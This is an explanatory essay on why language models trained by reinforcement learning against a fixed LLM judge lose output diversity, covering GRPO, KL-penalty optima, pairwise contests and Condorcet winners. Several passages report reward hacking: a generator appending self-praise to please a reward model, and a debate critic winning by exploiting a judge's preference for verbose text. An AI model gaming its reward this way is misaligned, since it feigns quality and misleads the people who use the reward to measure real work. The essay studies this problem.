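# Loss of output diversity when text generators are trained to win before a fixed judge

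## Training a generator to win before a judge, and what narrowing means

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own outputs. The model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For mathematics, the score can come from an answer key. Stories, research proposals and arguments have no answer key, so the score usually comes from a second language model, called the judge. This training can raise average quality but leave the model producing far fewer kinds of output, a loss researchers call diversity collapse, mode collapse or narrowing.

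### One run, from prompt to update

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a story writer like this as a baseline for their own method. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on stories that people had posted in reply to writing prompts on Reddit, then trained it with reinforcement learning. A judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model) compared each story the model wrote with the human story for the same prompt and picked the better one. The example below uses the same setup, with invented plots and numbers.

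The prompt is a request for a short story about a letter that arrives forty years late. The model under training is the generator, or policy, which defines a probability distribution over texts for any prompt. The generator samples eight stories from that distribution. One is a farce set in a sorting office, one is a ghost story, one is written as a police report, and three others each take a different approach. In the remaining two, an old woman reads the letter by a window and forgives her sister. The judge prefers those two to the human story, so they each get a reward of 1. It rejects the other six, which get 0.

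Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, turns these rewards into an update by grading each output against its own group. If story $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each winner has an advantage of +1.73 and each loser has one of −0.58. The update somewhat raises the probability of every word choice in the winning stories and somewhat lowers it for those in the losing stories. A clipping rule limits how far one step can go.

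Many runs also include a brake. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference model, and the training objective becomes

$$\text{expected reward} - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the generator, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) a measure of how far the first distribution has moved from the second. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Settings vary a good deal. The original GRPO experiments used $\beta = 0.04$ and 64 outputs per question; *POLARIS* (2026), a project on long stories, samples five stories per prompt and adds a human-written one to the group as a sixth member.

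A thousand steps later, the same prompt yields eight stories in which an old person reads the letter by a window and forgives someone, with different names and weather in each. The average reward has risen from 0.25 to nearly 1, and any one of the stories would please a reader who saw only that one. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the general pattern. Reward improves and the KL divergence settles, but no score for a single output reveals the collapse, because the collapsed outputs are good on whatever the score measures.

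Near that end state, the advantage formula penalizes a rare loser much more than it rewards each winner. If seven stories of forgiveness win and one surviving farce loses, the farce gets −2.65 and each winner gets +0.38. The formula is symmetric, so a lone winning farce among seven losers would get +2.65. GRPO therefore favors what the judge prefers, whether it is common or rare. If all eight stories win, the standard deviation is zero, and implementations then set the advantage to zero or skip the group, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains. The rewards then no longer push the generator in any direction on this prompt, and within that group only the KL penalty, if the run has one, can pull it back toward the farce.

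When the judge gives graded scores, dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If seven stories score 7.0 and one scores 7.1, the last gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had been the only winner in the group. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) drops the division because its reward is continuous and magnifying small differences would make updates unstable.

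### Why use a judge, and what stays fixed

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that anyone who had true labels would train on them. Judges are for tasks that lack such labels, such as open-ended research, summaries of long documents and trade-offs between values. Humans could judge the outputs in principle, but at eight stories per prompt, a single pass through the 25,000 training prompts of Damani and colleagues would require 200,000 verdicts.

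A model's verdict on creative writing is only a rough proxy for human judgment. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge at Alibaba to compare two pieces of writing. On pairs of cultural and creative texts with a known preference, it picked the preferred text 57.5% of the time. Their conventional reward model, which scores each text on its own, did so 64.7% of the time. Random mistakes tend to cancel over thousands of verdicts, but the generator drifts toward any consistent bias in the judge, such as one toward longer texts or consoling endings.

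Reward hacking occurs when the generator exploits such a bias without writing any better. When Jia and colleagues trained a generator against the conventional reward model, it began appending long explanations of how well its text met the request. Narrowing is a separate fault, though the two can occur together. A generator might narrow without reward hacking if it wins repeatedly on merit with one excellent plot. It might also reward hack without narrowing, by finding twenty different ways to exploit the judge's bias.

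A judge is fixed when its weights and instructions stay the same while the generator trains against it. Kenton and colleagues fixed theirs in this way. Other parts of the setup can still change. In *Writing-Zero*, the judge compares each of sixteen texts with one picked at random from the same sixteen, so the competing texts improve as the generator does, while the judge's standard stays the same.

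Two designs do not rely on a fixed judge alone. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* keeps training the reward model on the generator's recent outputs, because an old reward model may no longer be able to supervise a changed generator. The method that Damani and colleagues propose goes further. It adds a discriminator, a model that learns throughout the run to tell human stories from generated ones, and rewards the generator for fooling it. If half of the generated stories come to feature a window and a pardon, that feature becomes evidence of machine authorship, and its reward falls. A fixed judge that reads one or two stories at a time can't track how common a feature has become, so it rewards the thousandth window scene as much as the first.

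### Two meanings of "adversarial"

The word "adversarial" covers two arrangements in this field, and a run can have either without the other.

In one setup, the outputs compete. A story has to beat a human story, a randomly chosen story from its own group, or, as in the pairwise baseline of *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), every other story in its group, one at a time. The judge may decide without seeing any arguments.

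In the other, judging proceeds by argument. Kenton and colleagues had one model play both "Alice", who writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and "Bob", who writes a critique of it. A weaker judge reads the solution and the critique and decides whether the solution is right. They sampled the judge eight times per exchange and scored each role by its share of the votes, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Alice competes only against Bob, and her solution is never compared with another.

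The distinction matters for narrowing because competition among outputs determines what a story has to beat, while argument changes the evidence the judge receives. Argument does not automatically protect against a favoured style. In preliminary experiments without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew long, and he won on almost all prompts by exploiting the judge's bias toward verbosity. With limits of up to 150 words, the game stayed balanced and the judge stayed reliable for much longer than in a run without a critic. Those experiments tracked accuracy and the judge's errors on mathematics, so they don't show how debate affects the range of a writer's output.

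### What counts as narrower

Outputs can resemble one another in wording, meaning or template, and they can be alike in one of these ways but not the others. Similarity in wording is the most obvious, since the same phrases recur. Two texts are alike in meaning when they convey much the same content, whatever their wording. A template is a recurring structure, such as a type of opening, a plot shape, a family of research methods or a line of argument. Research proposals on unrelated subjects share a template if each applies a known method to a new dataset and promises an ablation study.

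In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that stories can become more varied in wording while becoming more alike in meaning. They followed Olmo 3, an open model family, from its base version through the later stages of training, and sampled sixteen stories per prompt. In the reasoning version, an index of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. That model was trained to imitate two other models, then by preference tuning, then by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so the result doesn't show that training against a story judge has this effect. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in mathematics between surface variety and variety of approach.

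The best illustration of templates comes from *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026), which collected 20,000 stories from four current models using five near-identical requests such as "Tell me a story". Just over half the stories contained a lighthouse, 26.5% had a character called Elias, and 88.3% used at least one of eleven words. The stories were not copies of one another, but the same small pool of names, trades and settings recurred across models from four different developers. Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source in the training data and could not explain the pattern by frequency alone. They did not test whether training against a judge caused it.

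Diversity has a scope as well as a level. Within-prompt diversity is the variety among repeated answers to one prompt, and across-prompt diversity is the variety among answers to different prompts. A generator that writes a very different story for each prompt, but repeats that story whenever it gets the same prompt, has plenty of across-prompt diversity and no within-prompt diversity. One that uses the same five plots for every prompt has some within-prompt diversity but very little across prompts. Karouzos and colleagues report that Kirk and others found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced both. GRPO computes advantages within one prompt's group, so even a contest that compares all eight stories about the letter gives no signal that their plot has also become the usual plot in stories about dragons.

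### Narrowing or better filtering?

Some loss of diversity is an improvement. A base model asked a question may return a sensible answer, an irrelevant one or a fragment of code. Training that removes the code fragments reduces diversity without doing harm.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the reported loss is of this kind. They compared Llama 2's answers to open-ended and controversial questions before and after alignment training. The aligned model's answers to the same question were more alike, but they were also far longer, and each tended to combine points that the base model had spread over several samples. The content that disappeared was mostly unhelpful. On yes-or-no controversies, the base model usually took one side, while the aligned model mostly presented both.

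This objection is fair for question answering, where an answer can include the opposing view in its next paragraph. It is weaker for fiction, because a story about forgiveness can't also include the farce or the police report that the generator might have written instead.

Where outputs have a checkable answer, the loss of errors can be separated from the loss of variety among correct outputs by measuring variety twice, once over all outputs and once over the correct ones only. Karouzos and colleagues did this for Olmo 3. On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, less than 10% of the drop in variety persisted among correct programs, so most of the drop came from the disappearance of errors. On IFEval, which checks whether a text obeys stated format instructions, 83.4% of the drop persisted. Stories have no such check. One can set a quality bar instead, but if the training judge decides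 which stories meet it, the loss of any style that judge scores low will be counted as the removal of bad writing. Damani and colleagues took a precaution against this kind of problem by evaluating their stories with a different, stronger judge and a different prompt.

### When it matters

Someone who wants one good story loses little from narrowing, and may gain. On the writing prompts in the Olmo 3 study, the variety in the sixteen samples fell from the equivalent of about 6.9 distinct stories to about 2.6, yet an LLM judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. A math problem with one right answer needs no variety in its result, and a firm may want its house style everywhere. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) builds a taxonomy on this basis, in which what counts as a meaningful difference depends on the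 category of task, and sameness is sometimes the aim.

The harm appears when outputs are used together. Ten people who brainstorm with the same generator may each get a respectable idea, only to learn later that they all got the same one. Fiction readers encounter the same motifs, such as lighthouses, in story after story. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* attributes the problem's persistence to the default output looking better while the loss is visible only across a whole corpus.

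On contested questions, narrowing can reduce a range of positions to one. The variety of meaning in the outputs of Olmo 3's reasoning version fell by 78% on PRISM, a dataset that includes contested questions about values. Karouzos and colleagues caution, however, that one cannot tell from a statistical measure of spread which perspectives disappeared.

Narrowing can also damage the training run itself. GRPO learns by comparing outputs within a group, so a generator that has stopped writing farces gets no feedback on whether a better farce would have won. The damage is easiest to measure on problems with checkable answers. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes trained models that settle on a few solutions and neglect other valid ones, and whose pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, falls. When the favoured answer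 is wrong, extra attempts that repeat it do not help.

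## Working out in advance whether the objective will narrow output

The optimum of a training objective is the distribution over outputs that scores highest on it. For the KL-penalized objective, a short calculation gives this distribution from how often the reference model writes each kind of output, how much the judge rewards each kind, and the penalty weight $\beta$. All three can be estimated before a run starts. If the optimum is narrow, better optimization brings the generator closer to it, so the usual fixes for a training run that has gone wrong make the narrowing worse.

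### The optimum under a KL penalty

Take one prompt, and let $r(y)$ be the average reward that the judge gives output $y$. Written out in full, the penalized objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Because $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log \exp(r(y)/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

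The denominators do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z$, gives a proper distribution,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

and the objective becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the generator. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible generator is exactly $\pi^*$.

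$Z$ is a sum over every possible text and nobody can compute it, but it cancels when two outputs are compared:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

So the final odds are the reference model's odds times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward gap.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) base an explanation of collapse on this formula, which was already well known. They draw two consequences from it. The first is that small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. With $\beta = 0.001$, a value they describe as common, an output that scores 0.1 more than another that was equally likely before training ends up more than $10^{43}$ times as probable. A judge that scores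 consoling endings only slightly higher than others is enough to cause this.

Second, when two outputs have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, and they keep the odds they had in the reference model at any value of $\beta$. Suppose the reference model writes the story of forgiveness 40% of the time and the farce 2% of the time, and the judge accepts both and rejects everything else. With a very small $\beta$, the trained model almost never writes the rejected stories, and the two accepted ones split about 95% to 5%, which is the same 20 to 1 ratio as before.

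GX-Chen and colleagues conclude from these two facts that, under common settings, the objective itself produces collapse, whichever algorithm optimizes it. The first half of the argument seems right for graded or probabilistic verdicts. The second half needs more care, because their informal standard for a diverse optimum is that all high-reward outputs have high probability, and the 95-to-5 split fails it. But the generator has kept all the variety among acceptable stories that the reference model had, and has filtered out only the rejected ones. Equal rewards preserve an existing imbalance, which matters if the reference model is already narrow, but they don't create a new one at the optimum.

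When reward and reference probability pull in opposite directions, $\beta$ decides which prevails. Setting the odds to 1 gives the value at which two outputs become equally likely:

$$\beta = \frac{r(b) - r(a)}{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with two good regions. One had reward 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference, and the other had reward 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula puts the crossover at $0.25/1.9$, or about 0.132, and the trained policy did switch its preference between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$. (The same condition underlies their remedy, which rescales rewards so that all good outputs end up equally likely.)

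An entropy bonus rewards the generator for spreading its probability across outputs, but the optimum still depends exponentially on reward. If the bonus has weight $\eta$, the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)} \exp(r(y)/(\beta+\eta))$. The bonus helps preserve diversity by flattening the reference model's imbalances and dividing reward gaps by a larger number, but when $\beta + \eta$ is small, nearly all the probability still goes to the highest-scoring output.

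### Ten templates and one slight favourite

Suppose the reference model answers the prompt about the late letter with ten templates, each 10% of the time. The judge compares stories in pairs. Forgiveness stories beat stories from each of the other nine templates 60% of the time, and all other pairings are even. In regularized self-play, each story is compared with one drawn from the current generator, and the objective includes the usual KL penalty.

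Let $p$ be the current share of forgiveness stories. A forgiveness story meets another one with probability $p$ and wins half the time, and otherwise wins 60% of the time. Its expected reward is

$$0.5p + 0.6(1-p) = 0.6 - 0.1p$$

A story from any other template wins 40% of the time against forgiveness and 50% otherwise:

$$0.4p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5 - 0.1p$$

Both rewards fall as forgiveness spreads, but the difference between them is always 0.1. Better opponents do not erode the favourite's lead. At equilibrium, then, the odds of forgiveness against each other template are $\exp(0.1/\beta)$ to 1, and since there are nine others,

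$$p = \frac{\exp(0.1/\beta)}{\exp(0.1/\beta) + 9}$$

At $\beta = 0.02$ the exponent is 5, $\exp(5)$ is about 148.4, and $148.4/157.4$ is 94%. The table's last column gives the average number of different templates in a batch of eight stories.

| $\beta$ | $\exp(0.1/\beta)$ | Favourite's share | Share of each other template | Templates among eight stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 10% | 10% | 5.7 |
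| 0.1 | 2.7 | 23% | 8.5% | 5.5 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 45% | 6.1% | 4.6 |
| 0.02 | 148 | 94% | 0.64% | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | over 99.9% | 0.0045% | 1.0 |

Most of the diversity loss happens as $\beta$ falls from 0.05 to 0.02. Someone who tries 0.1 and then 0.05 and finds the loss tolerable could easily halve $\beta$ again and lose almost all of the diversity.

The calculation also runs backwards. If a template has share $w$ in the reference model and a reward advantage $\Delta$ over all the rest, its final share stays below $s$ only when

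$$\beta > \frac{\Delta}{\log\frac{s}{1-s} - \log\frac{w}{1-w}}$$

The favourite stays below 50% only if $\beta$ is above $0.1/\log 9$, about 0.046. This is harder to achieve when the starting shares are uneven. If forgiveness had started at 40% rather than 10%, the same advantage at $\beta = 0.05$ would raise it to 83% instead of 45%.

Before any training, one would apply the formula to a real run by sampling stories from the reference model, sorting them by template, and having the judge compare templates. The estimated gap needs to be fairly precise because it appears in an exponent. With about 600 comparisons, a 60% win rate has a standard error of two percentage points. Even then, a gap between 0.08 and 0.12 at $\beta = 0.02$ gives a final share between 86% and 98%.

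Three details of the set-up can change the answer by a lot.

The first is that GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation before applying the penalty. In self-play half of all verdicts are wins, so with one match per story the standard deviation is about 0.5, and a gap of 0.1 counts as 0.2. The penalty coefficient of 0.04 used in the original GRPO experiments then acts like 0.02, which raises the predicted share for forgiveness from 58% to 94%. If nearly every story beats its opponent, as can happen when the opponents are fixed human stories, the standard deviation is smaller and the penalty is weaker still.

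Variation in reward within a template also matters. The example treats all forgiveness stories as equally good, but the formula applies to individual texts, so a template's final weight is its reference share times the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over its texts. For a given mean reward, this average is higher when the rewards are more spread out. Suppose two equally common templates both have a mean reward of 0.5, but every story in the first scores exactly 0.5, while stories in the second score 0.4 or 0.6 with equal frequency. At $\beta = 0.02$, the second ends up 74 times as common as the first, whereas comparing their average win rates would have predicted that they remain equally common.

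The derivation assumes the usual "reverse" form of the KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Some methods use the "forward" form, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, and GX-Chen and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that GRPO may have estimated it by accident. With the forward form, the optimal policy is $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where $\Lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the ten-template contest, this gives the favourite 32%, 59%, 82% and 91% at the four values of $\beta$ in the table. The forward penalty narrows output more than the reverse when $\beta$ is large. It narrows output less when $\beta$ is small, because the losing templates' combined share then shrinks roughly in proportion to $\beta$ instead of exponentially, though the output is still narrow at $\beta = 0.01$. The table applies only if the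 training code computes the reverse form, which is worth checking before relying on it.

### "The penalty rules out collapse"

One objection is that the KL penalty exists to prevent this narrowing, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) contains a supporting proof. In the paper, a generator learns to corrupt correct steps in mathematical solutions so that they still look right, while a process reward model, which grades solutions step by step, learns to catch the errors. Both models are trained with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus.

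In their appendix, they derive the same optimum as above with a Lagrange multiplier. They note that because $\exp(r/\beta)$ is always positive, any output with non-zero probability under the reference model keeps non-zero probability at the optimum. They call this full support and conclude that the generator cannot collapse to a deterministic or "low-support" distribution.

The lemma is true, but it doesn't help predict whether output will narrow. The generator has full support in every row of the table, including the one where forgiveness has more than 99.9% of the probability and each other template appears about once in 22,000 stories. At $\beta = 0.02$, 62% of batches of eight contain only forgiveness. Juneja and colleagues also note that the policy concentrates near the highest-scoring actions as the penalty's weight goes to zero, so the disagreement is about what counts as collapse.

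Full support is also a very weak requirement for a language model. The softmax function that turns the model's internal scores into probabilities gives every possible next token a positive probability, with or without a penalty. After any finite amount of training, an unpenalized generator that in practice writes only about windows and pardons still formally has full support.

Another version of the objection is that the KL penalty would deter collapse in long stories, but the penalty can be too small to stop a generator from settling on one template. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which concerns reasoning problems without labels, contains a lemma that collapsing the reasoning process incurs a KL penalty that grows at least linearly with the length of the reasoning. The lemma assumes that the collapsed model departs from the reference at a constant fraction of positions in the text, which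 settling on one template does not require. Suppose the generator stops writing the other nine templates and writes forgiveness stories exactly as the reference model would. Its KL divergence is then $\log 10$, about 2.3, whether the stories run to a hundred words or ten thousand. At $\beta = 0.02$, the penalty is 0.046. Raising the share of forgiveness stories from 10% to 100% adds 0.09 of reward against any given mix of opponents, about twice the penalty.

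So the penalty makes narrowing expensive and may or may not make it too expensive. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the relationship well: the pressure to collapse comes from maximizing expected reward, and the KL term only opposes it and needs careful tuning. (Its own proposal, inverse probability scaling, changes the reward term instead.)

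### Contests without a penalty

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) notes in its comparison of training objectives that the generator has an incentive to put all its probability on the highest-reward response if each output has a fixed reward and the objective has no regularization term. Pairwise contests need more analysis because an output's reward depends on the output it is compared with, and the story that does best against one opponent may do badly against another.

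Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, worked out when such a contest ends with a single output. They studied Nash learning from human feedback, in which two generators compete and each tries to maximize the probability that its own response wins. Training aims at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. The practical method includes KL penalties, but their analysis takes the penalty weights to zero.

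A Condorcet winner is an output $a$ that beats every other output $b$ with probability $P(a \succ b) > 1/2$. Their Theorem 3.1 assumes that no two distinct outputs tie. A pure equilibrium, in which the generator always gives the same output, then exists if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. When there is one, the only equilibrium is to always give that output.

The two players have the same options, so the most either can guarantee itself is half the wins. Suppose a Condorcet winner $w$ exists. Against an opponent who always plays $w$, a generator wins half the time when it also plays $w$ and less than half the time when it plays anything else. Always playing $w$ is therefore the only strategy that guarantees half the wins. Conversely, suppose a pure equilibrium exists at output $y$. No output can beat $y$ more than half the time, or the opponent would switch to it. If ties between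 different outputs are excluded, $y$ must beat every other output more than half the time, so $y$ is a Condorcet winner.

In the ten-template contest, forgiveness is a Condorcet winner. The other nine templates tie with one another, which breaks the no-tie assumption, but the first half of the argument still holds because it uses only the winner's own matches. Without a penalty, the equilibrium is therefore 100% forgiveness, whether its win rate is 51% or 99%. Under a KL penalty, the size of the win rate matters a great deal.

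A single judge with a strict ranking always supplies a Condorcet winner, because the output it ranks first beats every other. A judge that scores each output separately also creates a ranking, and if there is no tie for the top score, the top scorer is the winner. This holds even if the judge makes random errors, as long as the higher-scoring output wins more than half the time. The common Bradley–Terry model, which sets $P(a \succ b)$ to $e^{r(a)}/(e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)})$, satisfies that condition. The exception is a tie for the top score. If a judge gives whole-number marks and hundreds of stories get ten out of ten, the unpenalized objective has the same value whichever of those stories the generator produces, so it neither forces the generator to settle on one nor prevents it from doing so.

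Liu and colleagues assume that each labeller has a strict ranking, and find that groups of labellers usually lack a Condorcet winner when there are many responses. But a language model that compares two stories at a time need not have a ranking at all, because its preferences can form a cycle even when each one is reasonable. For example, it might prefer the farce to the ghost story for being funnier, the ghost story to the forgiveness story for being more suspenseful, and the forgiveness story to the farce for being more moving.

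Suppose the farce beats the ghost story 60% of the time, the ghost story beats the forgiveness story 70% of the time, and the forgiveness story beats the farce 80% of the time. A generator that always writes one of these will lose more often than it wins against a generator that always writes the story that beats it. At equilibrium all three must do equally well against the mix, so each must win half the time. Measured from 50%, the farce has a 10-point edge over the ghost story and a 30-point deficit against the forgiveness story. For these to balance, ghost stories must be three times as common as forgiveness stories. The same calculation for the ghost story makes farces twice as common as forgiveness stories. The shares are therefore one third farce, one half ghost story and one sixth forgiveness story.

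A cycle leads to such a mixture only if no single response beats all the others. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which the first three form a cycle, but the fourth beats them by 53%, 52% and 51%, so the equilibrium is the fourth response alone. The useful test of whether a run will narrow is therefore whether any one template beats all the others. A practitioner learns little about this from finding that a judge is inconsistent on some pairs of stories.

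A mixed equilibrium also guarantees little diversity. Under the no-tie assumption it must contain at least three outputs, since in a mixture of two, one would beat the other and replace it. Keeping only three outputs out of thousands would still be a severe loss. Those three could even share a template, because the theorem treats each distinct text as a separate output, so a generator that alternates among three wordings of the window scene is playing a mixed strategy.

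### Changing how much a win is worth

A designer might try to keep variety by changing the payoff, for instance by rewarding the logarithm of the win probability or giving extra credit for decisive wins. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied such changes in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, a follow-up with several of the same researchers. They replaced the payoff $P(a \succ b)$ with $\Psi(P(a \succ b))$ for a general function $\Psi$ and asked which choices of $\Psi$ keep the useful properties of the original contest.

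The first finding is that a Condorcet winner remains the unique solution for any $\Psi$ that assigns a value below $\Psi(1/2)$ to every probability under 1/2 and a value of at least $\Psi(1/2)$ to every probability over 1/2. $\Psi$ need not be increasing. Most sensible ways of rescoring wins will therefore still narrow the generator to the same single output.

The second finding concerns contests with no Condorcet winner. Suppose $\Psi$ is continuous at 1/2 and meets the condition just described. Then every solution is mixed in every such contest if and only if, for all $t$ between 0 and 1,

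$$\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) \ge 2\Psi(1/2)$$

and $\Psi(t) < \Psi(1/2)$ whenever $t < 1/2$. In plain terms, a win and the matching loss must together be worth at least as much as two draws. Raw win probability passes, since $t + (1-t) = 1$. The log-odds, $\log(t/(1-t))$, also pass, because a win and the matching loss cancel.

Maximizing the logarithm of the win probability can narrow output to a single template even when no template beats all the others, because the logarithm penalizes heavy defeats so strongly. In an invented contest, three bold templates form a cycle in which each beats the next 99% of the time, and a fourth, bland template wins 49% of the time against each of them. Under raw win probability, the generator mixes the three bold templates and drops the bland one. Under the logarithm, a 1% chance of winning scores $\log 0.01$, about −4.6, and no victory can offset this because even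 a certain win scores only 0. A bold template averages about −1.8 against an even mix of the three, while the bland one scores $\log 0.49$, about −0.7, against any of them, so the generator settles on the bland template alone.

The result depends on the payoff being continuous at 1/2. Shi and colleagues show that a discontinuous payoff with only three levels, for a majority win, a draw and a majority loss, also keeps solutions mixed, even where it violates the inequality. They also prove that no smooth, learnable transformation can guarantee that the equilibrium is unique and matches a chosen target distribution, so tuning the payoff is not a reliable way to give ten templates equal shares, for example.

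### What the optimum leaves out

All of this describes where training would end if it ran to completion with perfect optimization. Real runs stop early, when $\beta$ has less influence. In an idealized update with step size $\eta$, the log odds between two equally common templates start at zero and at first rise by $\eta$ times the reward gap at each step. This initial rate doesn't depend on $\beta$, which determines where the log odds level off. Two runs with $\beta$ at 0.05 and 0.01 can therefore look equally varied for a while, and a short pilot may provide little evidence about which of them is safe.

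GX-Chen and colleagues found mild narrowing in their experiment closest to open-ended writing. They used GRPO to train a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, against a fixed reward model on prompts from real conversations. The average number of functionally distinct answers barely changed, from 4.01 before training to 3.96 after, with standard errors of about 0.25. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193. Evidently, a model can train for a whole run without reaching the narrow optimum of its objective.

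Imperfect optimization can also narrow output more than the optimum does. The same researchers trained a model to produce either a 1 or a 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across a range of $\beta$ values, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, most often 1, which the base model already preferred. They present this as support for their theory, and it fits the claim that equal rewards never help the rarer answer. But according to the formula, equal rewards should also preserve the base model's odds. Unless those odds were already extreme, the trained model should still have given both answers, and something in the training process prevented this.

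A plausible mechanism is that training amplifies early chance differences. A group that happens to contain more correctly formatted 1s than 2s makes 1s more likely, and the next group contains still more of them. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account for reasoning tasks, in which methods such as GRPO reinforce the first high-reward solution they find. It attributes this to the "mode-seeking" character of reverse KL, a tendency to cover one peak of a target distribution and ignore the rest. GX-Chen and colleagues object that this intuition comes from models too rigid to represent several peaks, whereas a language model can represent them. They have the stronger argument about the optimum, but the path training took in the example with 1s and 2s looks more like the one Li and colleagues describe.

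Even if an equilibrium exists, training may not reach it. Juneja and colleagues don't claim to find theirs, since a solution in the space of distributions may not correspond to any network weights that gradient training can reach. Training against a cyclic judge may therefore not produce the mixture that the theory allows. The generator might instead write mostly farces for a time, then mostly forgiveness stories, then mostly ghost stories, so that any single checkpoint would look collapsed.

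The formula's largest omission for a story writer is probably generalization across prompts. It treats each prompt separately, but one network writes all the stories. Suppose the judge gives higher scores to stories about letters when they include forgiveness, but forgiveness makes no difference to its scores for stories about dragons. The formula predicts no change in the dragon stories, but the weights that make forgiveness more likely in the letter stories may also make it more likely in the dragon stories. The KL penalty resists this only on prompts that appear in training. On other prompts, forgiveness could become more common in dragon stories even though no judge has rewarded it there.

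## Choosing how verdicts become reward: scores, pairwise wins, tournaments and debates

The designer partly chooses the reward gap between two templates, which we have treated as given so far. The same judge produces different rewards depending on whether it scores each story alone, picks winners in pairs, ranks a whole group or reads arguments first. None of these methods rewards an output for being different from the others. They differ in how long they keep giving different rewards to outputs that are already good, and in how they reward a good output that comes second.

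### Scores for one output at a time

A pointwise judge marks each story without comparing it to the rest of the group, so the forgiveness story and the farce can both get 9 out of 10. When every story in a group gets the same mark, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. That helps variety, because the judge's slight preference for forgiveness no longer affects training once both kinds of story have reached the top of its scale.

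People who train these systems tend to regard the same event as a failure. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call it "discriminative collapse" in *ArenaRL*. They argue that as a model improves, its outputs grow more alike and their scores bunch together, for instance between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale up to 1. When they had a judge score the same outputs repeatedly, its scores for a single output varied about as much as its scores for different outputs. GRPO then divides by the small spread in scores, which magnifies differences that are mostly noise.

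Zhang and colleagues list length preference among the things that decide these close calls, so not all of this noise cancels out. Pointwise scoring therefore relieves the pressure on variety only when scores tie exactly or the designer removes the division by the standard deviation. Exact ties are much more likely with whole-number scores than with decimals.

*Tournament-GRPO* raises a related worry that when a judge scores several criteria, the generator may satisfy the easy or stylistic ones first, and training may then neglect subtler ones such as insight or use of evidence.

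### Wins in pairs

A judge that must pick one of two stories can't call them equally good. *UniCreative* (2026), which trains models for both long and short creative writing, gives the usual reasons for preferring pairwise comparisons to scores: they match human intuition better and reduce variation caused by differences in prompt difficulty. It also argues that comparisons reduce reward hacking such as padding. This is plausible but not guaranteed, since a judge that prefers long texts can easily see which of the two is longer.

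Jia and colleagues trained Writing-Zero with pairwise verdicts throughout. They started from a pretrained 32-billion-parameter model, used no supervised examples of the task, and report that Writing-Zero writes competitively and resists reward hacking.

The effect on variety depends a good deal on the opponent. With a fixed opponent, such as the human story in Damani and colleagues' setup, the reward can saturate much as a score can. Once the farce and the forgiveness story both beat the human story every time, they earn the same reward.

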